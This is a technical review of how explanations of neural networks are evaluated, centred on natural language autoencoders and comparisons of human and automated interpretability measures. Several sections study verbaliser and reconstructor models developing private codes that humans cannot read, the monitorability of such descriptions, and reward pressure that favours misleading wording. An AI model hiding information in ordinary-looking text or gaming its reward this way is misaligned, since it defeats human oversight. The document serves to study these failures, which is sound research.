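A label for a latent has to cover thousands of inputs, while a natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs of English about a single activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method in May, describes the output as "natural-language text we can read directly". People can read this text, but it is harder to establish whether they learn from it what the activation encodes. Researchers have mostly tested this with machines as readers.

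### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a target model and make two more copies of it. One copy becomes the verbaliser, which here describes an activation in English instead of answering questions about it. The other becomes the reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. A round trip has four steps:

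1. The target processes a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, rescaled to length 1.
2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, in a place where the vector for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbaliser generates one.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs its best guess at the activation, ĥ. It sees neither h nor the original text.
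4. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Training lowers the average error over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from its description. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for openly available models, it generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

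This objective doesn't require readable English, and an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 texts that broke off at a random point and asked which features a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

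During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the text near ordinary language. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for each next token with those it had just after the warm start. In simplified form:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A description in strange wording gets a lower reward, even if it allows a good reconstruction. But the penalty is no larger for a false sentence than for a true one that the verbaliser was equally likely to produce after the warm start.

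### Whose success the score measures

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructor) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

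FVE measures a kind of uplift, because it compares the reconstruction with the mean activation, which is the best guess for a reader who has no description. But the reader is the reconstructor, and a person could not take this test because nobody can turn a paragraph into thousands of numbers. The reconstructor is a copy of part of the target and has trained on a huge number of the verbaliser's descriptions, so its success is weak evidence that any other reader would succeed.

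One result shows how much the score depends on this reader. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reconstructor scored 0.84 when it read the verbaliser's descriptions and 0.27 when it read the original text. The original text contains everything needed to work out the activation, because the target computed the activation from it. Dingeto takes the gap mainly as a sign that the descriptions do more than restate the text. It also means that a text can score low even if it would tell a person a great deal.

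FVE is also a poor test of whether a description includes a particular fact. If a fact accounts for 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out lowers FVE by only 0.005, for example from 0.700 to 0.695. And a higher FVE does not always go with a more informative description. Among the autoencoders for three Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of five tests of whether a description revealed something the researchers could check. The targets differ too much to draw a firm conclusion from this.

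### Looking for hidden meaning

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could in principle share a private code, in which word choice or order carries information that no person would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or reordered their bullet points, and measured how much FVE fell. These changes should destroy a code that depends on exact wording but leave the ordinary meaning intact.

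These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. FVE fell much more when the researchers removed contradictory claims or condensed a description to two or three sentences, but both of these edits also remove ordinary information. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of hidden meaning.

Dingeto's results for the Qwen autoencoder are similar:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
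|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also had another language model reword descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different conversation would. But 5% of the rewordings moved it more than 25% as far, even though a language model had rated such rewordings as keeping the original meaning. Denamganaï could not tell from the text which rewordings these were.

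All of these tests look for codes in the wording, so they would miss a code made of ordinary but false statements. For example, if a verbaliser mentioned medieval history whenever the text was a legal contract, a French translation would preserve the signal, and both versions would mislead a human reader. Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in small models trained on synthetic stories.

### Which claims to believe

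False statements are common even without a code. For a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Three patterns help to sort the claims:

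- Claims about the theme are true more often than claims about details. Given a text on Korean historical records, a description might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty but name a chronicle that the text does not.
- Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, on average. This is too noisy to settle individual cases.

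Anthropic therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. This is sensible, but the researchers established the three patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The method is useful mainly for claims about the model's processing, such as "the model suspects a test", and there is nothing to check those claims against. Repetition is an especially uncertain guide to whether they are true, because the same verbaliser writes every description and can repeat a mistake.

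A later change to the training reduces false claims but has the same limit. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a short final stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each claim with the text and possible continuations of it, then rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, although applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised, so the stage did not directly train the verbaliser to get them right.

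### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's audit, published in July 2026, measured how many of a description's specific claims the reconstruction depends on. A language model selected the claims and changed them one at a time. If a description mentioned a fire in Leeds, for example, the model might change "Leeds" to "York". The audit then gave the edited description to the reconstructor and compared the scores before and after the change. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

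Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% (about 32 claims) at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10. This measurement requires precise edits. An earlier editing model often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large.

Dingeto calls the result a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. When an activation was known to encode a topic, a related control detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit also missed 72% of grounded claims, the true share of grounded claims would still be only about 7.5%. However, the detection rate for specific claims may differ from the rate for topics.

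The activations partly explain this. Linear probes recovered specific facts from them with only about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. If the activation contains no information about where the fire was, neither city name can improve the reconstruction. An ideal description would then leave the city out, but training does little to make the verbaliser omit it.

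A verbaliser may guess a detail correctly from the topic, which makes the claim true but not grounded, so the 2% is not the share of claims that are true. People could still learn something about the text from such a claim, but not about the activation. Dingeto separately tested whether it helps to generate several descriptions and pick the most truthful. About 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen description were false, and choosing the best of five lowered this only to about 69%.

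### Identifying a state and describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well on reconstruction without being true of the activation. It only needs enough information to pick out the right activation, much as a phone number identifies a person without describing them.

Denamganaï measured the two abilities separately in October 2026, using 40 conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, the test compares the verbaliser's description with eight alternatives. The reconstructor turns every candidate c into an activation and scores it by

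score(c) = cos(reconstruction from c, h)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. In the identification test, the alternatives are descriptions of other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination test, the alternatives are copies of the right description with one claim changed. In one case, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims stayed the same. Here the original won only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The standard error is 6.7 points, with 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with pure guessing.

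Denamganaï also used the reconstructor to match descriptions to activations among all 40 conversations. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with the falsified ones. Choosing one conversation out of 40 takes at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits of information, which the topic alone can often supply.

One false claim makes little difference to the score because the reconstruction already misses the real activation by an angle of typically 22 degrees. Changing one claim increases this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that keeps every claim increases it by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore tends to fall more when a true description is reworded than when one of its claims is made false.

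Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers gave one autoencoder a normal warm start and warm-started another on deliberately implausible summaries. The two autoencoders reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language-model judge rated 7.6% of the first one's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's.

The test behind the 60.2% figure assumes that the original description is true. Verbalisers make many false claims, so in some pairs both versions may be false. If both were false in half the pairs, and the reconstructor did no better than chance on those, it would have scored about 70% on the rest.

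Second, the figure does not estimate how well a person would do. Denamganaï presents the reconstructor as a best case for a human monitor, because it has learned the verbaliser's habits and the test compares its output with the real activation. But a person who reads "trademark" in the description and has to choose between "trademark" and "copyright" will pick "trademark". They will be right whenever the description is right, and will have no way to notice when it is wrong. The experiment does show that the reconstruction score would hardly help them notice such errors. All of the changed claims concerned the conversation, so claims about the model's plans or beliefs remain untested.

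Anthropic's strongest evidence about such claims comes from interventions. When a description said that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, they edited a description so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and the model gave more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this result as evidence that the original description had captured the model's belief about its reward.

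Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt containing the same words. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about descriptions that mention being tested. These become more common when a prompt looks more like a test, which would happen if the model suspected a test, but also if the state only encoded how artificial the prompt looks.

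### Does a description add anything to the text?

People who read a description usually have the original text too, so a fair baseline has to use that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests. They use the tests to compare autoencoders, not to show that the descriptions reveal something new.

Bazzani and Mossing designed tests to fill this gap. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog post's writer, the period of an old book or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. They removed documents that gave away the answer. The model answered once from the text and once from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried for each question. The activations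 apparently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly.

This test gives better evidence than a reconstruction score, because a reader other than the reconstructor used the descriptions to answer questions with known answers. But the uplift depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less for a description to add. The test also compares answers based on the descriptions with answers based on the text, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions add for a reader who has both.

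Descriptions may be less useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's answer. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve predictions over using the transcript alone.

### What human readers have done

None of these studies of natural language autoencoders measured how well people decode an activation with and without a description. Dingeto and Denamganaï used the reconstructor as the reader, and Bazzani and Mossing used language models. Anthropic's test on a model with a hidden objective also used machine auditors. Without access to the training data, they found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

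Anthropic's researchers read descriptions themselves when investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Human readers succeeded in this case, but they were experts and the case study had no comparison group. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader could recognise descriptions that mention a test, but not that those descriptions were true.

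A controlled human test looks feasible. Bazzani and Mossing inject the vector for a known concept into the target model's activations and check whether the description mentions that concept. People could see the same text, with or without the description, and choose the injected concept from a list. They could not infer the answer from the text because the injection doesn't change it.

The closest controlled experiment with people used the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, rather than descriptions of activations. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in that reasoning influenced later ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved simple maths problems. The researchers then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. If its meaning changed,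 they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to the target sentence, the sentence the model wrote instead after the deletion, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

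One question shows the kind of knowledge this requires. The problem was how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to plan its next step instead of stating the distance. An obvious but incorrect choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

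Deleting the restatement changed nothing, probably because the model could still get the distance from the problem. A participant who chose the restatement may have understood where the number came from and still got the question wrong. This may happen more often with simple maths problems, because the reasoning repeats so much of the question. The experiment shows that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand the reasoning as a whole.

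People were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% of the time on Qwen-3's, where their ordinary reading habits led them to do worse than chance. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the particular questions could account for much of the difference.

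## Where do the measures disagree, and why?

When researchers apply two measures to the same explanations, the scores can differ in level, which matters for estimating how much people understand, or in ranking, which matters for choosing between methods. This is usually because the measures test different things or use different populations of readers. Random error also causes disagreements, especially when only a few people judge each item.

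### Judges that give higher marks

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that answers questions about the parts of a network, such as which filters respond to dogs. People and two language models rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. The table shows the average ratings for two networks.

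| Rater | Face generator | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| All people | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| Claude Opus | 4.60 | 4.52 |

Both language models gave higher marks than people overall, but the size of the gap depends on which people they are compared with. On the face generator, Claude's average was 0.43 points above the beginners' and 0.84 above the experts'.

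GPT-5.1's higher ratings come almost entirely from two qualities, ease of understanding and coherence. On the other five, its average is within 0.04 points of the human average, and it was slightly stricter than people about correctness. Some of the difference may not be leniency, since a capable reader may find the answers easier to follow.

If the judges' marks differed from people's by a constant amount, the choice between two methods would not change. Chouman and colleagues report that the judges put the seven qualities in the same relative order as people did, but this claim does not cover the order of the answers. It also holds only loosely, since the rank correlations between people's marks and the judges' range from about 0.2 to 0.7, and people marked usefulness lowest while GPT-5.1 marked correctness lowest.

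The human raters also hardly agreed about individual answers, with chance-corrected agreement close to zero for both networks. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the experts' stricter marking and note that two raters' marks were usually within one point of each other. But marks can easily fall that close together when the average is 4 out of 5. If people don't agree on which answers are better, the study cannot show whether a language model would pick the same ones.

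### Topics that only the machine ranks clearly

Word intrusion tests whether people can see what a topic's words have in common. Researchers who build topic models usually replace it with topic coherence, which a program calculates from how often the words occur near each other. For two words, the most common version is

NPMI = log[ P(both) / (P(first) · P(second)) ] / −log P(both)

where P(both) is the probability that a short stretch of text, typically ten words, contains both words. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and both occur in 0.5%, it is log(50)/log(200), or about 0.74.

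*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared coherence scores with human judgements for three topic models, the classical model LDA and two neural models. At least fifteen people judged each topic, either by finding an intruder word or by rating how well the words fitted together. The neural model D-VAE had clearly the highest coherence score. The human scores were closer together, with D-VAE doing better on word intrusion and LDA doing better on ratings.

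Coherence scores can disagree with how well people find the intruder, as two topics from the *New York Times* show. One contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which occur together in property listings. Its coherence was high, at 0.30, but only 23% of people found the intruder, not much better than the one in six who would find it by guessing. Another topic, which contained "city", "mayor", "governor" and "officials", had a coherence of only 0.09, but everybody found the intruder.

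Part of the disagreement arises because some readers didn't know the words. People said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the other neural model, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose. Specialists might therefore have agreed more with the automated score, but even without those answers, the automated score exaggerated the differences between models.

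Hoyle and colleagues tested how often coherence scores are wrong by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 50 topics and treating them as competing models. Depending on the version of the score and the human task, 19% to 48% of the significant differences in coherence did not appear in people's judgements. Yet none of the forty papers on neural topic models that they reviewed included a systematic human evaluation.

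*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau et al., March 2026) repeated the comparison on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students looked for intruders in topics from six kinds of model. Top2Vec's topics had the highest coherence, but the students were least accurate on them, at 69%. They were most accurate, at 90%, on topics from BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence. Across all six kinds, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy is −0.6, though six are too few to establish that the true relationship is negative.

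The students had training in the field, so unfamiliar words are a less likely explanation. Some intruders were harder to spot than others, but correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by only 1.35 points and left the ranking unchanged. The margins of error are wide, though.

A second group of five students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this test, which agrees with an automated measure of how few words its topics share. The two human rankings can both be right, because a model can keep its topics distinct without giving each one a theme that people recognise.

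### Ratings, predictions and decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings and simulatability with performance on a real decision. The decision was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. In one experiment, 183 people predicted a simulated AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and gave their own answer. Everyone saw two kinds of explanation, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

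| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, decision task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between tasks. In the decision task, most preferred the list of ingredients, although it made them more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The prediction scores did not show this difference.

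Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. In support of this, when eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers also repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

Even on the real task, whether similar meals or ingredients lead to higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. It was right 75% of the time in this study, which gives an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients. If accuracy stayed the same for cases where the AI was right and for cases where it was wrong, ingredients would do better if the AI were right more than about 83% of the time. This threshold is rough because the 3-point difference when the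 AI was right could be due to chance.

### Heat maps that find the object

Automatic scores for heat maps often measure how well a map matches a box that someone has drawn around the object the classifier named. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether maps with better scores also help people decide if the classifier's label is correct.

For Grad-CAM maps of everyday objects and animals, three such scores correlated only weakly with people's accuracy, at 0.15 to 0.22. For a second method, and for both methods on dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. This is probably because the scores measure something different from what people need for the task. For example, a map can highlight a dog perfectly without helping anyone tell whether the classifier named the right breed.

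Two features of the analysis make the correlations hard to interpret. It covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always yes and "accuracy" measured how often people accepted the label. Also, only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy estimates for individual photographs are noisy. If people are right 80% of the time on average and the true accuracy varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect measure would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.63 (the noise ceiling). A correlation of 0.22 is low even against that ceiling, though not as low as it would be against a maximum of 1.

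The group averages give stronger evidence that the maps did little. On the everyday photographs, some of which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM maps, 72.4% with only the classifier's confidence, and 72.1% with maps of the most prominent object, which were unrelated to the classifier. Seeing three similar pictures from the training data raised accuracy to 76.1%. On dog breeds, however, the similar pictures made people less accurate, perhaps because lay people could not tell closely related breeds apart.

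### The same pixels for people and a classifier

Researchers can also give a machine reader the same test as people. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed 62 people partly hidden photographs of happy and angry faces. Three heat-map methods determined which pixels were visible, from the most important 5% up to the most important 60%. The classifier also labelled the masked photographs.

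With 6% of the pixels visible, the classifier was more accurate than people. With more than 45% visible, people made no mistakes, while the classifier was right only about 60% of the time. The three methods could be clearly ranked by people's accuracy, with guided backpropagation first and the plain gradient last, but not by the classifier's.

The scoring explains part of the reversal. People could answer "I don't know", and did so 64% of the time when 6% of the pixels were visible, while the classifier always had to choose. If people had guessed in those cases, they would have been right about half the time. That would have raised their accuracy by about 32 points and might have removed the classifier's lead.

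The classifier was also right on only about 59% of the full set of 69 happy and 45 angry faces, less than the 61% it would have scored by always answering "happy". A classifier this close to guessing can hardly distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The missing ranking may therefore be due to this particular classifier, and a better one might have matched people's results.

### High scores on random networks

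In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled the latents and performed the fuzzing test. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a difference.

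As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores then fell close to chance, so not every label scores well on the test. A network with random weights still represents the same word consistently, and a sparse autoencoder can find this pattern.

The latents of the two versions did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, as measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract latents, but stayed low in the random versions, so most latents there responded to one token or a few.

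A label such as "the word 'the'" is accurate for a latent of this kind, and a person could easily use it. The score therefore correctly reflects how decodable the latent is, but it is not evidence that the network has learned something. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not demonstrate that a trained model has meaningful latents, though they do not claim that trained models lack them. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

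Researchers still rely on these scores. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses SAEBench's version as its measure of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes the score as closely aligned with human assessments and uses it to compare neurons. A model with few neurons active at once scored 0.866, while an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667. Guessing would score 0.5. Scoring a version of the sparse model with random weights would show how much of the 0.866 depends on training.

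### Running a network on its explanations

A label may pass a fuzzing or detection test but be too vague to replace the activation it describes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this on one layer of a small language model. They trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Llama 3 8B then read a label for each latent and predicted from the text how active the latent would be. The researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions and ran the small model.

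The model predicted text about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero. It performed like an early version trained on only 10% to 15% of the data. The transcoder caused some of the damage, since even with the real latent activations the model performed like a version trained on 25% of the data.

The main problem was false alarms. Llama correctly recognised about 80% of the inactive latents. If it also recognised 80% of the active ones, it would score 80% on a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. But in the layer, it would find about 26 of the 32 active latents and wrongly activate about 6,500 others, so only one in 250 of its activations would be correct. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be. This removed many false alarms but also many correct activations.

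The two measures roughly agreed on which labels were better. Labels with high detection scores led to fewer errors of both kinds, and replacing the best-scoring latents did less harm than replacing random ones. The measures disagreed mainly on whether the labels were good enough, since even one of the best labels can be too imprecise to run the network. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might do better. The failure also doesn't show that people can't use a single label, since that doesn't require predicting 32,768 latents at once.

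### A correlation of 0.8 and two different winners

Researchers often justify an automated score by its correlation with human scores over many units, such as DreamSim's correlation of 0.80. A score with a correlation this high can still give the wrong result when used to compare two similar methods, because the correlation mostly reflects the large differences between units.

Suppose methods X and Y each produce explanations for 100 units. Within each method, both the human and the automated scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and their correlation is 0.8. The averages are:

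| Method | Human score | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 80% |
| Y | 72% | 82% |

People do better with X, but the automated score favours Y. The correlation over all 200 units is the covariance divided by the variance, which is the same for both scores. Within each method, the covariance is 0.8 × 15² = 180 and the variance is 225. The averages of X and Y lie one point either side of the overall average, in opposite directions for the two scores. This subtracts 1 from the covariance and adds 1 to the variance:

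r = (180 − 1) / (225 + 1) ≈ 0.79

If the automated averages were swapped, so that both scores favoured X, the correlation would be (180 + 1)/226, or about 0.80. The correlation therefore depends very little on whether the two scores agree on the winner.

Testing more units helps only if the automated score's errors are random. In that case, the wrong method would score higher about 26% of the time with 25 units per method and about 10% of the time with 100. But a score can also consistently favour one method, as coherence favoured D-VAE's specialised topics. In this example, a bias of 3.6 points towards Y is enough to reverse the ranking, and testing more units would make the wrong ranking look more certain. To detect such a bias, researchers have to compare the human and automated averages for each method separately.

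### What each measure can show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people or language models | Whether an explanation seems clear and convincing | Whether it is true or improves anyone's answers |
| Predicting a model's outputs | Whether readers can anticipate its behaviour | What a particular unit encodes |
| Recognising strongly activating inputs | Whether people can spot what activates a unit most | Whether they understand its moderate activations |
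| Correlation between a name and a unit's activations | Whether the name fits the unit on one dataset | Whether it fits other data or describes the unit's effect on the output |
| Detection and fuzzing with a language model | Whether a machine can use a label to find activating text | Whether people can use it, or whether the network learned what it describes |
| Topic coherence | Whether a topic's words occur near each other | Whether people can see what connects them |
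| Overlap between a heat map and an object | Whether the map highlights the object | Whether it helps people judge the classifier's label |
| Reconstruction from a text description | Whether a trained reconstructor can recover the activation | Whether the description is true or useful to people |
| Replacing activations with predicted ones | Whether explanations are precise enough to run the network | Whether a person can use a single explanation |
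| Performance on a real task | Whether an explanation helps these people with this task | Whether they know what the internal state encodes |

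## What do the measures miss once a model is trained to score well on them?

Researchers usually apply these measures to existing explanations. When a score is used as a training reward, training favours whatever raises it, including wording that no person could follow. Natural language autoencoders are especially vulnerable to this because their reward comes from the reconstructor, a model that reads the explanations and is trained alongside the model that writes them.

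### Why relabelling leaves the reward unchanged

Let h be an activation and z the message that describes it. The mutual information I(h;z) is hard to calculate because it depends on p(h|z), the true probability of each activation given the message. Researchers can train a decoder q(h|z) to approximate p. On average log q is never higher than log p, so

I(h;z) ≥ H(h) + E[log q(h|z)]

where E is the average over activations and messages. The target model stays fixed, so H(h) is constant and training can raise the bound only by raising the last term. Autoencoder training does this when it reduces the squared reconstruction error. If q is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the reconstruction, log q is a constant minus a multiple of that error.

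The writer can send π(z) instead of z, where π is any one-to-one relabelling of the messages, and the decoder can retrain until q′(h|π(z)) = q(h|z). Every term in the average then stays the same, so the reward does too. Denamganaï connects this to Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal's only meaning comes from the convention that sender and receiver settle into.

Suppose an activation encodes one of four equally likely topics (law, medicine, sport or cooking), so H(h) is 2 bits, and the vocabulary consists of those four words. If the writer uses a different word for each topic and the decoder has learned the code, they score the full 2 bits. There are 24 such codes, and the table shows how often a person who takes the words literally would get the topic right.

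| Words that keep their ordinary meaning | Number of codes | Reward | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two | 6 | 2 bits | 50% |
| One | 8 | 2 bits | 25% |
| None | 9 | 2 bits | 0% |

The average accuracy over the 24 codes is 25%, the same as guessing. For nine of the codes, people would do better if they ignored the message.

Relabelling leaves the score unchanged only because the decoder is retrained. Suppose the decoder stayed fixed and gave 97% probability to the topic each word normally names and 1% to each of the other topics. The ordinary code would score 1.96 bits, and a code in which no word keeps its meaning would score −4.64 bits.

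The codes in this example get the same reward, but a misleading code can also get a higher reward than an honest one. Suppose sport never comes up, and the four states are law, medicine, recipes and restaurant reviews. An honest writer uses "cooking" for both recipes and reviews, so the decoder has to guess between them half the time, and the writer gets 1.5 bits. A writer that uses the spare word "sport" for reviews gets 2 bits, but the share of topics that a literal reader gets right falls from 100% to 75%.

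### Private codes in synthetic stories

Dingeto found codes of this kind in a sandbox where the truth of every claim was known. The texts came from two templates, a story and a marketplace, with slots filled at random. Dingeto read the activation at a chosen point in the text, so the activation could not contain the values of later slots.

Private codes developed in all five runs with standard training. A code shows up as a claim that is grounded but false, meaning the reconstruction depends on the wording although the wording is wrong. In slots with codes, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot whose value came after the activation, so the verbaliser could not have known the value, but any word there could still carry a signal to the reconstructor.

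The reconstruction scores looked good throughout, at 0.71 to 0.86 on the scale where 0 is chance, even though the descriptions revealed little of the information present in the activations. In the marketplace template, probes could read some slots from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbaliser stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

Dingeto tested whether the codes were private by swapping in an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The share of grounded claims in the slots with codes fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, which they should have lost if the independent reconstructor were simply worse at reading. The result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor had learned from sentences with different phrasing and slot order.

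The sandbox is a toy with a closed vocabulary and small models, but a similar sign appears in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. When Dingeto trained an autoencoder on an ordinary version of this model, 48% of the words it produced were grounded but only 6% were true. Neither Dingeto nor Denamganaï found a private code in the larger released autoencoder for Qwen.

Using a stricter measure as the reward did not help much. Dingeto tried two ways of training the Qwen verbaliser to make more grounded claims. Both raised the score used in training, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbaliser had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units counted in the score.

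Searching for high-scoring text can also defeat the measure without training. Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would otherwise cause.

### What long training does to descriptions

Unreadable text is a more obvious failure than a private code. In some early runs, better reconstruction came with garbled text. The warm start prevented this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality still declined steadily during training, which they find unsurprising because nothing in the reward favours good writing.

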